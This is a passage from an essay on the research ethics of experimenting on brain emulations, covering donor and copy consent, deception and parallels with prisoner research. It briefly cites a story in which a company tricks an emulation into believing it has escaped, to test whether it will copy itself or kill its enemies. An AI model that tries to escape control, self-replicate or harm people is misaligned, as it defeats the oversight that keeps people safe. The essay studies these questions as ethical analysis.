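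These are all opinions about survival, and someone who expects to survive has not thereby agreed to be studied. Frozen Futures came closer to asking about consent by describing a future in which a simulation of the respondent's mind did menial work, such as running space probes. A third of those who found this plausible were very bothered by it. Max Marty, who ran the survey, later wished it had included a question about contracts. If someone takes 100 dollars today, promises to pay back 50 in 200 years, and is then simulated 1,000 times, the debt might fall on one simulation, all of them or none. A laboratory faces the same problem with consent because it wants one donor's signature to bind 1,000 simulated people.

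The copies would also share the donor's opinion. One of McKenzie's respondents pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation. If the donor thought that emulations were other people, the copies would presumably deny having consented.

### Emulations built from many donors

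The argument from identity fails when an emulation has thousands of donors, as Bradley and Saad's Emma does. With 5,000 volunteers, each would contribute one part in 5,000 to the averages she starts from, and she would presumably remember none of their lives. Their signatures would authorise the use of their scans, but none of the signatures would be Emma's. Even Rothblatt treats a mind with no single original as a new being, compares making one to having a child, and expects ethics boards to require a much more cautious process.

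Volunteers would also struggle to withdraw. The World Medical Association lets donors withdraw their data only while the data are identifiable, and averaging could make them unidentifiable. If a volunteer withdrew in time, the laboratory could recalculate the averages without that person's data, and the result would barely change. But if Emma were already running, the laboratory would have to edit her at the request of someone she had never met.

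An emulation built from scans of two donors might remember parts of both lives. If one donor had agreed to experiments and the other had refused, the laboratory should follow the refusal, since it could not experiment only on the part that came from the donor who agreed.

### What the donor's form would have to contain

An adequate consent form for the thousand-copy experiment would describe it from a copy's point of view. A donor who accepts the psychological theory should expect to wake in a simulated room, remember signing the form, and learn that eight years of memory tests lie ahead. No original would be left to go home, so the donor could expect only futures as a research subject. The form would also have to disclose that the laboratory might run many faulty versions before it had a saved state worth copying. Koene lists the discarding of imperfect emulations among the field's ethical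 problems.

| Clause in the form | Effect |
|---|---|
| Researchers may record from the living brain, at stated risks | Valid research consent, which the donor can withdraw |
| After legal death, technicians may preserve, slice and scan the brain | Valid as an anatomical gift for research |
| The laboratory may store the scan and the saved state for 50 years but may not sell them | Valid as broad consent, subject to an ethics committee |
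| It may run trial versions and discard faulty ones | Permits this use of the donor's data, but does not settle what the laboratory owes the faulty versions |
| It may start up to 1,000 copies and run them at 100 times normal speed for 30 days | Removes the donor's objection to creating them |
| It may test a memory change that could alter personality | Records the donor's wishes, which a copy may reject |
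| Copies may not refuse or withdraw | None |
| The scan may kill the donor | None in most legal systems |

The donor's refusal would have more force than the donor's agreement. If the donor crossed out the clause allowing the laboratory to start copies, the laboratory should not start any, and this would wrong nobody because the copies would never exist. Even if the donor left the clause in, the laboratory would still need each copy's own agreement before experimenting on it.

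The clause that forbids copies to refuse experiments would be invalid however it was worded. If a copy is the same person as the donor, the clause waives the donor's right to withdraw, which the Common Rule does not allow. If the copy is a different person, the donor cannot waive that right on the copy's behalf.

The donor's agreement to die in the scanner is equally ineffective. Consent does not excuse killing in most legal systems, and laws on assisted dying cover patients who meet medical conditions, not volunteers for a brain scan. The fifth point of the Nuremberg Code also prohibits experiments expected to kill the subject, except perhaps when the physicians conducting them are also subjects. To act lawfully, a laboratory would have to wait until the donor had died of something else, and then start preserving the brain at once.

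## Asking the emulation itself for consent

A laboratory can ask an emulation for consent only once it is running, so no emulation can consent to being started. Rothblatt argues that nobody can have a right to decide whether to be born, because a being would have to exist before it could use the right. Under Rothblatt's proposal, a guardian or ethics board would decide for the emulation as parents do for a child, with the same duty not to harm it intentionally.

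### Consent to being started

Rothblatt proposes that developers work in four stages. They would first build software that can reason about moral questions but is not conscious. They would then add emotions that end in a "black box", where nobody feels them, and then the memories of the person being copied. Finally, a "consciousness bridge" would join the three modules. The developers would need approval to switch on the bridge, at first only briefly and for a small part of each module, much as drug companies begin with a very small dose in a healthy volunteer. If instruments showed a serious problem, the developers would put the mind to sleep.

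This plan suits a mind that engineers design in parts, but a scanned brain can't be separated so neatly. The circuits that carry emotion are intertwined with those that carry memory and judgement, so a laboratory could hardly run the donor's reasoning without also running much of what produces the donor's feelings. The black box is also doubtful. Rothblatt relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that pain is not suffering unless there is a self to suffer it. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they thought babies were too undeveloped to feel pain as adults do, and few doctors would defend that now.

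An emulation's first run could be short, just as the first dose in a drug trial is small. A laboratory could run the emulation for one subjective minute, study the record for signs of panic or seizure, and get fresh approval before running it for ten. The comparison with drug trials supports this caution, but it does not resolve the emulation's lack of consent, because the volunteer in a drug trial has agreed to take the first dose.

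Rothblatt also has the board both give consent and review the study, two jobs that American law keeps apart. Under the Common Rule's consent section, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a legally authorised representative consents for somebody who cannot, while the board reviews the study. A board that did both would be checking its own decision. The donor could instead choose a separate guardian before the scan. Chomanski similarly suggests that, if emulation preserves identity, people could hire an agency in advance to protect their emulated lives.

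The comparison with having children shows that creating somebody without their consent is not always wrong. But parents do not usually have a child in order to experiment on it, and children grow out of their dependence. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alone change the child's personality or kill it. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept in a world where everybody acts justly, and plainly may not in a world where people enjoy cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends largely on what stops Balthasar from abusing the device. By that standard, a laboratory that is accountable to nobody should not start an emulation, even if its staff are kind.

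*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that creators should design and treat AI systems so that the systems are likely to approve of having been created. It adds that nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, because its makers could have engineered the approval. To apply this test to the thousand copies, the guardian would have to predict whether the donor would be glad to wake as a research subject.

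Even a favourable answer would only permit researchers to start the emulation. A relative who decides for an unconscious patient loses that authority when the patient wakes up, and a faithful copy would be a competent adult as soon as it could hold a conversation.

### Capacity and free choice

Once the copy can answer for itself, its consent has to meet the first point of *The Nuremberg Code*, which requires the subject to have legal capacity to consent. In Utah, where the law denies personhood to software, a copy might lack that capacity, and the Code would then bar anyone from experimenting on it. A laboratory could argue that the Code protects only human beings, but it could not then claim that the copy's agreement had any legal value.

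Psychiatrists who assess mental capacity usually look for four abilities: to understand the facts, to appreciate that they apply to oneself, to reason about them and to express a choice. A new emulation might well lack the second ability. It could correctly state that the donor had died and that a computer was running a model of the donor's brain, and still feel sure that it was lying in a hospital bed and would soon go home.

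An emulation's free choice is at risk because the laboratory can choose its state of mind when asking for consent. The company in Bradley and Saad's story discovers that Emma does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is back from a pleasant holiday. Similar trials could find the mood in which she would agree to almost anything. A programmer could also edit an emulation to make it more agreeable, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even very capable AI systems when somebody has engineered that consent. The Nuremberg Code forbids any "ulterior form of constraint or coercion", which ought to cover both practices. A board should therefore choose in advance which saved state to interview and forbid edits before the interview, although the emulation would still depend on the laboratory for its existence and might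 be afraid to refuse.

Wolfson warns that an emulation's refusal may be only programmed output, and the same applies to its agreement. Mistaking such output for consent is the more serious error because it could harm somebody who never agreed, while mistaking it for a refusal means losing an experiment.

### What to tell an emulation

The Common Rule lists what researchers must tell subjects, and much of the list applies to an emulation once someone works out what each item would mean for it.

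| Item in the Common Rule | What a copy would need to know |
|---|---|
| Purpose and procedures | It is an emulation, the donor is dead, and programmers will alter its synapses to test a memory change |
| Expected duration | 30 days by the clock, but a little over eight years for the copy |
| Foreseeable risks | The change may alter its personality |
| Approximate number of subjects | 999 others share its memories up to the moment of copying |
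| When investigators may end participation | Who controls the computer and can pause, restore or delete the copy |
| Consequences of withdrawing | What the laboratory will do with the copy if it leaves |
| Whom to contact | A person outside the laboratory, and how long a reply will seem to take |

The list does not mention earlier runs. A copy would presumably want to know whether the laboratory had started the same saved state before and what happened to those versions. The Belmont Report, on HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* page, supports telling the copy. It suggests the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", who may want to know considerably more than a patient does because the volunteer does not need the procedure for their own care.

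An outside contact would be little use to a copy running at 100 times normal speed, because the copy would wait more than three months for a reply sent the next day. The laboratory should therefore hold the consent interview at normal speed. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's work raises the question of whether human emulations have a right to live in real time so that they can interact properly with the rest of society. A right to real time only while deciding about an experiment would be a modest version of this. Between conversations, high speed would help, because the copy could have a week to think while the interviewer waited about an hour and 40 minutes.

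An emulation could not understand any of the risks without knowing that it is software. Learning this could be a terrible shock, and a technician might want to delay the news out of kindness. The donor could lessen the shock by recording a message for the emulation before the scan. The emulation would probably remember recording it.

The Belmont Report suggests oral or written tests of understanding, and the duty to check is stronger when the risks are more serious. An interviewer from outside the laboratory could ask the copy to explain the experiment in its own words, then ask questions it could not answer by reciting the form. For example, the interviewer could ask what the copy will remember if the laboratory restores it to that morning's save, or what happens to it if another copy leaves. The Nuremberg Code makes checking consent a personal duty, so the lead scientist could not blame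 the interviewer for a bad result.

### Asking until the answer is yes

If a copy refuses, the laboratory can restore the saved state and ask again, and the restored copy will not remember having refused. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of agreement, independently of the others. The chance of at least one yes in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.994,

or 99.4 percent. On average the laboratory would need only 20 attempts. An interview that lasted an hour for the copy would take 36 seconds at 100 times normal speed, so the laboratory could make all 100 attempts in an hour. It could also start 100 copies side by side, ask them all at once and keep one that agreed.

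An emulation that ran identically each time would always give the same answer. Its answers would vary if the program included random noise, as real neurons do, or if the interviewer changed the wording or the tone. A laboratory that learned from each refusal could soon get consent more than 5 percent of the time. In Bradley and Saad, Emma's makers erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again when she makes a choice they dislike, so they don't have to rely on luck.

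A yes obtained by asking an emulation repeatedly until it agrees is almost no evidence that it is willing. A reluctant emulation might agree 5 percent of the time and a keen one 95 percent. If the laboratory asks once, a yes is 19 times as likely from the keen emulation. If it asks up to 100 times, it will almost certainly get a yes from either, so the answer no longer distinguishes them. A researcher makes a similar mistake by testing 100 useless drugs at the usual 5 percent significance level and publishing only those that seemed to work.

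The laboratory might argue that each attempt creates a new person, so it has merely asked 20 people and found one who was willing, as recruiters do for ordinary trials. The comparison is partly fair, but people who decline an ordinary trial go home, whereas the laboratory ends a copy's run because the copy declined. The Common Rule requires that refusal carry no penalty. The copy that agreed also does not know that 19 others with its memories and values refused, which a reasonable volunteer would surely want to know. If all the attempts involve the same person, that person refused at the start and the laboratory ignored the refusal.

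The defence would be stronger if the laboratory kept every copy that refused running in decent conditions and told the willing copy about them. Even then, the laboratory could copy the willing one a thousand times. Bostrom and Shulman fear that copying unusually compliant minds could produce an "enormous exploited underclass".

To stop a laboratory from restarting an emulation until one run consents, a board could make the first refusal binding and have someone outside the laboratory log every start, including parallel ones. The laboratory would register the saved state and the interviewer's script before the first run. If the emulation refused, the laboratory could not start another from the same donor's scan and ask that one instead. The rule would cover the whole scan because the laboratory could otherwise switch to a state saved a minute later. The laboratory could ask again only if the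 emulation that had refused was still running and remembered refusing, and if something relevant, such as the risk, had changed.

The Common Rule offers a precedent for a binding refusal. If people have refused broad consent, a board cannot waive consent and let researchers use their identifiable data or tissue. A log of every unsuccessful request to the emulation would be new, since the records a board must keep include proposals, minutes and sample consent forms but not such requests. For the log to be reliable, somebody other than the laboratory would also have to control access to the saved state, because otherwise the laboratory could delete a run in which the emulation refused and nobody else would know.

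The rule would sometimes exclude a willing subject who said no in the shock of waking. With the numbers above, the laboratory would lose 5 percent of willing emulations, but it would enrol only 5 percent of reluctant ones, compared with 99.4 percent if it could ask 100 times.

### Whether one copy can consent for the others

A laboratory that needs a thousand subjects could ask one emulation for consent, save its state just after it agrees, and start all the copies from there. Every copy would remember agreeing, and would have about as good a claim to that decision as a person waking up has to a decision made the night before. But the agreement must have covered what happens to each copy. If the emulation expected one version to do the tests while another went free, it did not agree to be any of the thousand.

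If the laboratory makes 1,000 copies and then asks only copy 1, the other 999 have not consented. Copy 1's answer would be good evidence of what the others would say, but only while they didn't differ in any way relevant to the decision. Copies kept in identical rooms could stay that similar for days, but a technician could end the similarity by making an alarming remark to one of them.

When emulations run at high speed, one copy's consent can stop representing many of the others within hours. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 copies run at 100 times human speed and that each has a 1 percent chance per subjective day of changing its mind. About ten would object after one subjective day, which lasts 14.4 minutes by the clock, and about 260 would object after 30 subjective days, which last 7.2 hours.

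Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances might share rights and responsibilities, since people are already held responsible for what their earlier selves did. Their examples are intellectual property and reputation. Business partners can sign contracts for one another but cannot consent to surgery on another's behalf, and changing an emulation's working memory is much more like surgery.

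A board could reasonably require the laboratory to ask the emulation for consent before copying it, then ask each copy before its first test and periodically after that. Conducting 1,000 one-hour interviews at normal speed would occupy 25 interviewers for a 40-hour week, which a large clinical trial could manage. Asking the copies would also test the original agreement. If a few refused, the laboratory would have to release them from the tests, but if 950 refused, the original agreement was probably a fluke and the board should treat the first request as having failed.

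### Studies that need deception

People may behave differently when they know what a researcher is looking for, and emulations presumably would too. To test whether the memory change had made a copy less honest, the laboratory might want the copy to believe that nobody was watching. In Bradley and Saad, the company often tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped into the real world, to see whether she will try to copy herself or kill her enemies.

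The Nuremberg Code rules out consent obtained by fraud or deceit and makes no exception for psychological research. The Belmont Report allows incomplete disclosure only if it is necessary for the research and not merely convenient, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling subjects the truth afterwards where appropriate. It also requires researchers to answer direct questions about the study truthfully and never to hide a risk to gain cooperation.

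Under the Common Rule, a board can generally let investigators omit or alter parts of the required disclosure only if the research as a whole involves no more than minimal risk. The thousand-copy experiment would not meet that condition, because the memory change could alter personality. The laboratory could still tell the copies that it would not reveal some features of the study until the end, which the Belmont Report says is sufficient in many cases. A copy that agreed to this could reasonably do a word-list task without knowing its purpose.

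Not telling a copy that it is an emulation would be far worse. It would conceal the risks of editing, restoration and deletion, which are all more than minimal, and the laboratory would have to lie as soon as the copy asked where it was. Explaining the deception afterwards might not help. If the laboratory then restored the copy from a state saved before the explanation, the restored copy would not know about the deception and might go straight into the next round.

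Human subjects who agree to a particular deception are on their guard, which can spoil the study. An emulation could avoid this problem by agreeing to the deception in full detail and also agreeing to forget the conversation. Restoring a state from before the conversation would not work, because the laboratory would then be deceiving an emulation that had never agreed. Deleting only the memory of the conversation is easier to defend, since people who forget signing a form have still signed it. Nobody yet knows how to delete a single memory cleanly, so the deletion would need its own review. If the emulation asked during the study whether any of this was real, the researchers would still have to tell it the truth.

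## Emulations as captive subjects and the rules for research on prisoners

Even an emulation's fully informed consent could mean little, because the laboratory owns the computer and controls the simulated room and how long the emulation runs. Prisoners are the closest human parallel. They depend on their keepers for food, company and eventual release, and since 1978 federal regulations have limited what American researchers may do with them, even when they volunteer.

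### Why volunteering in prison became suspect

Before 1940, American prisoners seldom took part in medical research that offered them no benefit. In 1944 doctors from the University of Chicago, working with the Army, began infecting volunteers at Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois with malaria to test drugs for soldiers in the Pacific. More than 400 men took part, and the press admired them. One of them, the murderer Nathan Leopold, later had his sentence cut from 99 years to 85 as a reward. *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, reports that the American Medical Association thought so well of prison research that it opposed giving people convicted of especially serious crimes the privilege of volunteering.

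The experiments at Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia were harder to admire. From 1951 to 1974 the dermatologist Albert Kligman tested cosmetics, skin creams and mind-altering drugs on inmates there for companies and the Army. Dow Chemical paid him to put dioxin, a toxic contaminant of weedkillers, on prisoners' skin. The tests paid far more than prison jobs, and many of the men were awaiting trial and needed money for bail.

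In November 1975, members of the commission that later wrote the Belmont Report visited the State Prison of Southern Michigan at Jackson, where two drug companies had put up their own research buildings. About 800 of the 5,200 inmates were in the pool of subjects. The commissioners spoke to 80 prisoners, including some who had never volunteered, and all of those they asked wanted the research to continue. Participants said they felt free to refuse. Their strongest complaint was that officials held their pay down to the level of pay for other prison work.

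The National Commission concluded that prisons lacked the freedom and openness that research on prisoners required. It reasoned that when people regularly do things they would avoid in better circumstances, respecting them means protecting them from whatever pushes them to do so. It would have allowed research of no benefit to the subjects only for compelling reasons and in prisons that met a long list of conditions. These included uncensored contact with outsiders, a grievance committee with elected prisoners on it and, where security permitted, cells that inmates could lock themselves.

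A thousand copies of an emulation who all said they were happy to take part would be in much the same position as the prisoners at Jackson. Their answers would deserve some weight but could not show what the copies would choose if they had somewhere else to go.

### The psychosurgery case in Michigan

A Michigan court had already dealt with a case much closer to the memory experiment. In 1972 two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic in Detroit planned to compare a hormone-suppressing drug with brain surgery as treatments for uncontrollable aggression. The surgery would destroy part of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in fear and anger. They hoped to recruit 24 detained patients but found only one suitable for the operation, whom the court called John Doe. Prosecutors had charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse, and he had then spent 17 years in a state hospital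 without a criminal trial.

Doe signed a consent form, and two review committees approved the plan. Doctors were about to implant electrodes in his brain when a lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, alerted the *Detroit Free Press* and sued. The state withdrew the funding, and the court freed Doe because his detention was unconstitutional. In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the three judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court then held that an involuntarily detained mental patient could not validly consent to experimental psychosurgery, and that no parent or guardian could consent on the patient's behalf.

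The judges required consent to be competent, knowing and voluntary. They thought years of having staff make nearly every decision for him had weakened Doe's ability to make this one. Nobody understood the surgery well enough to tell him what it would do. Above all, his release might depend on pleasing his doctors. Doe had needed the hospital's permission to have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family, and the judges called such a setting "inherently coercive" even if nobody applied direct pressure.

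In January 1973, while still confined, Doe told a member of one of the committees that he would want the surgery even if he were free. Once he was free, he withdrew his consent. By then he may have learned more about the risks from the trial, so freedom was perhaps not the only cause. Still, his case is a reason not to rely on what captives say they would do if they were free.

Two of the court's three reasons apply to the thousand copies from the start. Nobody knows how the memory change would affect their personalities, and they have more to fear from displeasing the laboratory than Doe had from displeasing the hospital. The third, about competence, would apply later. A newly started copy has the habits of a free adult, but it might find refusing much harder after five subjective years in which technicians decided everything, so its first answer could be its most independent.

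The laboratory could answer the judges' worry about irreversible surgery by offering to restore a copy from before the edit, although that copy would lack everything the emulation had lived through since. A stronger argument is that the ruling has narrow legal reach. It came from a trial court, which cannot bind other courts, and it left detained patients free to consent to accepted brain operations. The judges also relied on the constitutional rights to privacy and to free speech, which in their view had to include a right to generate ideas. Those rights restrain governments, so they would not bind a private laboratory.

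### Applying subpart C to the copies

The federal rules on research with prisoners are in subpart C of 45 CFR 46. They would not cover emulations even if emulations counted as human subjects, because HHS defines a prisoner as an individual involuntarily confined in a penal institution. But the department could write similar rules for emulations, and most of subpart C's requirements have a fairly clear equivalent.

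Subpart C first limits what researchers may study. They may study the causes and effects of imprisonment or criminal behaviour, or prisons as institutions, if the risk is minimal. They may also study conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis, and practices that are reasonably likely to improve the subject's own health or well-being. A 2003 waiver also allows some epidemiological research. By analogy, a laboratory could study how emulations cope with isolation, investigate a fault that only emulations develop, or test a repair on an emulation that needed it.

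The thousand-copy experiment fits none of these categories. The laboratory would probably argue that a better working memory would improve the copies' well-being, but nobody can yet say that the change is likely to leave them better off. The rules would therefore prohibit the experiment even if the copies consented.

For research within the categories, the ethics board must check that the advantages of taking part, such as better food, medical care and earnings, are not so large compared with ordinary prison life that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. A laboratory could offer an emulation more time to exist, which is a stronger inducement than any available in a prison. A prisoner can turn down a study and return to a cell, but a copy that does so may be put back into storage. The laboratory would not have to state the offer, since the copy would know that the laboratory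 pays to keep it running.

A board could deal with this only by requiring the laboratory to guarantee running time before it asked for consent. The National Commission similarly thought that prisoners should be able to get an adequate diet, medical attention and an income without joining a study. Each of the thousand copies would need a guarantee of at least the eight subjective years that participants would get, at a speed that let them talk to people outside. This would be expensive, because eight subjective years take roughly the same amount of computation at any speed, and a copy that refused would cost about as much to run as one that agreed. The laboratory would therefore have good reason to ask one emulation first, rather than start a thousand and hope they said yes.

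A laboratory could still compensate emulations with extra running time. The commissioners discussed a scheme in which a sponsor would pay what volunteers outside prison earn, but the prisoner would receive only the usual prison rate. The difference would go into a fund for all the inmates, or the prison would hold it until the subject's release. A laboratory could likewise pool the extra hours for every emulation it held, including those that had refused to take part.

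Subpart C also requires that the risks be ones that free volunteers would accept. This may be impossible to check for emulations, because every one in existence might belong to a laboratory. Biological people are a poor substitute, because they can say whether they would accept a change of personality but have never had to make that decision as software. The commissioners suggested including free people in a study if there was doubt about whether researchers had taken it to prisoners because of its risk. For emulations, the nearest equivalent to free people would be a group that an independent body housed and promised to keep running whatever they decided. If they turned the experiment down, the laboratory should not offer it to its own copies. Until such a group exists, a board could not find that the requirement had been met.

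The selection of subjects must be fair to all prisoners and safe from arbitrary interference. Researchers must normally choose control subjects at random. A random draw is as fair as selection can be among copies that are still identical, so any favouritism would come earlier, when the laboratory chose whose brain to scan.

Participation must have no effect on parole, and prisoners must know this in advance. At Jackson, officials kept research out of each man's prison record so that the parole board would not learn of it. For an emulation, the equivalent of parole would be a transfer to a computer outside the laboratory, or permission to go on running after the study. In a prison, the researcher, the warden and the parole board are different people. In the thousand-copy experiment, one organisation does all three jobs, so it knows which copies cooperated when it decides on their release.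 Somebody outside the organisation would have to make those decisions without seeing the research records.

Finally, the board must include a prisoner or a suitable prisoner representative, and most of its other members must have no connection with the prison. A copy held by the same laboratory would be a weak representative, since it would depend on the laboratory as much as the subjects do. An emulation living elsewhere would be much better. The first emulation would have no other emulation to represent it, so its board might have to appoint someone who had known long confinement or complete physical dependence, such as a former prisoner or a patient who had spent months on a ventilator.

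### A captive made for the purpose

A laboratory that followed all these rules could still be wronging its subjects. Prisoner research is done on people whom a court has already confined for other reasons, but the laboratory confines the copies in order to study them, and they have committed no crime. Bradley and Saad include confinement among ten wrongs that the company in their story does to Emma while trying to make her safe and useful. The table compares these wrongs with the thousand-copy experiment.

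| Wrong | What the company does to Emma | The thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, knowing it will harm her | Similar, though the harm is less certain |
| Destruction | Deletes many versions of her | Depends on what happens after day 30 |
| Suffering | Causes her pain, confusion and grief, mostly not for her benefit | Likely if the memory change goes badly |
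| Deception | Misleads her about where she is | Avoidable |
| Brainwashing | Deliberately changes her beliefs and goals | Not intended, but her values are not the only ones an edit could alter |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts and behaviour | Hard to avoid during tests |
| Exploitation | Uses her labour without fair pay or free agreement | Likely if the enhancement makes money |
| Confinement | Prevents her from leaving | Yes |
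| Stunting | Limits her abilities for reasons that do not benefit her | Not intended |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no say in the rules she lives under | Yes, under present law |

Obvious improvements would not fix all of these wrongs. Bradley and Saad point out that paying prisoners or slaves may be better than not paying them, but they can still be exploited. Giving an innocent prisoner more freedom inside the prison does not make the imprisonment just. The company could appoint a welfare officer to defend Emma's interests, but the officer would have no power over the laws and markets that also shaped her life. Bradley and Saad add that an emulation might suffer in ways no human can imagine, so a company that had dealt with all ten wrongs could not be sure that no others remained.

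The laboratory would control everything the copies could do, mainly for other people's benefit, so it seems to owe them at least the protections in the rules for prisoners. This holds even though Emma's story is not a prediction and few laboratories would commit every wrong on the list, and even if "confinement" is the wrong word for a being that has no other computer to run on.

### Vulnerability in degrees

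Confinement matters less if the captive can get what it needs from somebody else. Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability: B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, only A can supply it, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski calls this extreme vulnerability and treats each condition as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if there are several independent suppliers, if the thing is useful but not necessary, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse.

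Prisoners are vulnerable on this scale, but courts can order a prison to feed them and relatives can send money. An emulation needs computation even to think, and it can get this only from the laboratory, which no law requires to supply it. Chomanski distinguishes this dependence from that of aeroplane passengers, who choose to put their lives in others' care and do so only briefly, whereas an emulation never chose its dependence and might never escape it.

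In Chomanski's thought experiment, a genie offers Balthasar complete power over a child. The offer poses a problem for institutions as well as for Balthasar, because even if he means well, somebody has to decide whether anyone should be given such power. Inspectors could watch him, but they would be as selfish and ignorant as other people. Chomanski doubts that requiring licences to make emulations would help, since companies with money at stake could capture the licensing office, and he has similar doubts about ethics boards.

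Chomanski's alternative is to have protectors compete for emulations. Emulations that could earn money would hire protection agencies and switch to a rival if the service was poor. Even agencies that weren't especially kind would look for mistreated emulations, because each one would be a possible customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

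The scheme suits a working emulation much better than a research subject. The thousand copies would spend their time on memory tests and might earn nothing. If they looked for work, each would compete with 999 equally qualified copies, which would push their wages down towards the cost of running them. They would also need a way to reach an agency, and the laboratory controls their communications. Where the law denies personhood to software, they might be unable to sign a contract. An agency that moved a copy to its own computers for safety would also gain the power over the copy that it was supposed to guard against, at least until the copy moved again.

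Chomanski accepts that the market would fail emulated animals, which cannot choose an agency, and proposes letting outsiders sue an abusive laboratory and keep part of the damages. Chomanski recognizes the risk that plaintiffs would profit from abuse and might hope for more of it, but suggests that companies insuring emulation makers would have an interest in preventing abuse. Secret laboratories would be a problem under any system, though unusual energy use might reveal them. The right to sue seems more useful to the thousand copies than the right to choose an agency, because somebody else could use it for them.

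### Owning the hardware

Giving the emulation ownership of its computer would also reduce the laboratory's power. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's suggestion that emulated people should have legal protection or ownership of their hardware, "since it is in a sense their physical bodies". Sandberg adds that encryption or tamper-resistant machines might help. An unauthorised edit would then resemble an assault, and researchers would need the emulation's permission each time they wanted access. These protections would also give emulations something like the locks that the commissioners wanted for prisoners' cells.

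Chomanski objects that ordinary, fallible people would still have to enforce the ownership. That is true of every law, including those that protect human bodies, so it hardly shows that ownership is useless. The practical difficulties are greater. A computer needs electricity, cooling and a building, so a copy could own its machine and still depend on a landlord to keep it running. The copy might also sell the machine or lose it to a creditor, unless the law forbade both. The thousand copies would probably share a cluster of processors, and none would have a processor of its own, so each would need a right to a fixed share of the cluster's capacity.

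If emulations used encryption, copies made from one saved state would all remember the same password, and each would have to choose a new one before it had any privacy from the others. Encryption that kept technicians out would also keep out an inspector looking for signs of distress.

Where emulations could not legally own property, a trust could hold their hardware for them. They would then depend on a trustee who was not running the experiment. This separation may matter more than ownership, because it would let an emulation refuse the researchers without defying whoever kept it running.

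### The cost of a near-ban

Strict protection has already left prisoners without research that might have helped them. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) reports that in 1997 New York State held an estimated 9,456 prisoners with HIV, only eight of whom were in clinical trials. Prisoners who met the committee said they wanted access to research and could decide for themselves.

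The Institute of Medicine therefore proposed replacing the permitted categories with a judgement of each study's risks and benefits. Its proposal would still rule out most biomedical studies until earlier trials had given some evidence that the treatment was safe and effective, and would normally limit prisoners to half the subjects. A national panel, working in public, would consider exceptions. Researchers would also have to consult prisoners and prison staff when designing a study. Subpart C still uses the categories. The Declaration of Helsinki has moved towards inclusion. PREPARED, a research-ethics project, says it asked for the 2024 wording that allows vulnerable people to be "fairly and responsibly included in research".

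The same worry applies to emulations, perhaps more strongly. Early ones might have seizures, confusion or failing memories, and some of these faults would have no established treatment. If every attempt at repair counted as forbidden research on a captive, the emulation would go on suffering. The Institute of Medicine's limits would also not work as they stand, because there might be no free emulations to take part in the earlier trials or make up the other half of the subjects. Every early study would then need the national panel's approval as an exception.

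Subpart C's category for research that may help the subject would let a laboratory try to repair a damaged emulation but would still exclude the thousand-copy experiment. The *Kaimowitz* ruling is harder to reconcile with treatment, because it did not let detained patients consent to experimental surgery even when their own behaviour tormented them and established therapies had failed. An outside trustee could end the detention before asking for consent, by moving the emulation to a computer that the laboratory did not control and guaranteeing its running time. Doe gave his doctors a different answer once he was free to leave, and an emulation should also be able to answer after its detention ends.

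## Weighing risks against benefits and choosing who bears them

A board would have to refuse the thousand-copy experiment if its risks were unreasonable, even if every copy had moved to an independent computer and then agreed to take part. Under the Common Rule's approval criteria, which East Carolina University reproduces in *Criteria for IRB Approval*, the board weighs those risks against any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge that can reasonably be expected from the experiment.

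Federal agencies have given ethics boards little guidance on how to compare risks with benefits, according to Baugh, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues (2025) in *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*. They surveyed 148 chairs of American ethics boards. Two-thirds found early drug trials, which rest mainly on laboratory and animal results, harder to assess than later ones. About 91 percent rated their board's work on early trials as excellent or very good, although more than a third did not feel very prepared for key parts of that work. The first edit of a human emulation would be an early trial too, and boards would have even less evidence for assessing it.

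### Judging each procedure separately

Researchers testing a promising drug may add a spinal tap only to collect data, and a board that assesses the trial as a whole may overlook the tap's risk because of the drug's benefits. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* recommends assessing each procedure separately, which makes it easier to find net risks, meaning risks that no benefit to the same subject outweighs. Doctors should not impose any net risk in ordinary care, as *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* points out, but researchers may impose a sufficiently low one.

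*The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes two such methods. In Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's component analysis, the board separates therapeutic procedures, which may directly help the subject, from non-therapeutic ones. It accepts a therapeutic procedure if experts honestly disagree about the best treatment (clinical equipoise), the procedure is consistent with competent care, and the risk is reasonable for the possible benefit. It accepts a non-therapeutic procedure if the researchers have minimised the risk and the expected knowledge justifies it. For vulnerable subjects, that risk must also be no more than slightly above minimal.

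David Wendler and Franklin Miller's net-risks test applies the same steps to every procedure, without sorting them into therapeutic and non-therapeutic. The board reduces every risk, then asks whether each procedure's possible clinical benefit makes up for the risk that remains. If it does not, the net risk must be low and the procedure's social value must justify it. Finally, the board adds up the net risks to check that the total is not excessive. Supporters of the test think the line between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures is unclear. *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) defends component analysis against it.

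For the thousand-copy experiment, the list might look like this:

| Procedure | Possible benefit to the copy | Main risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
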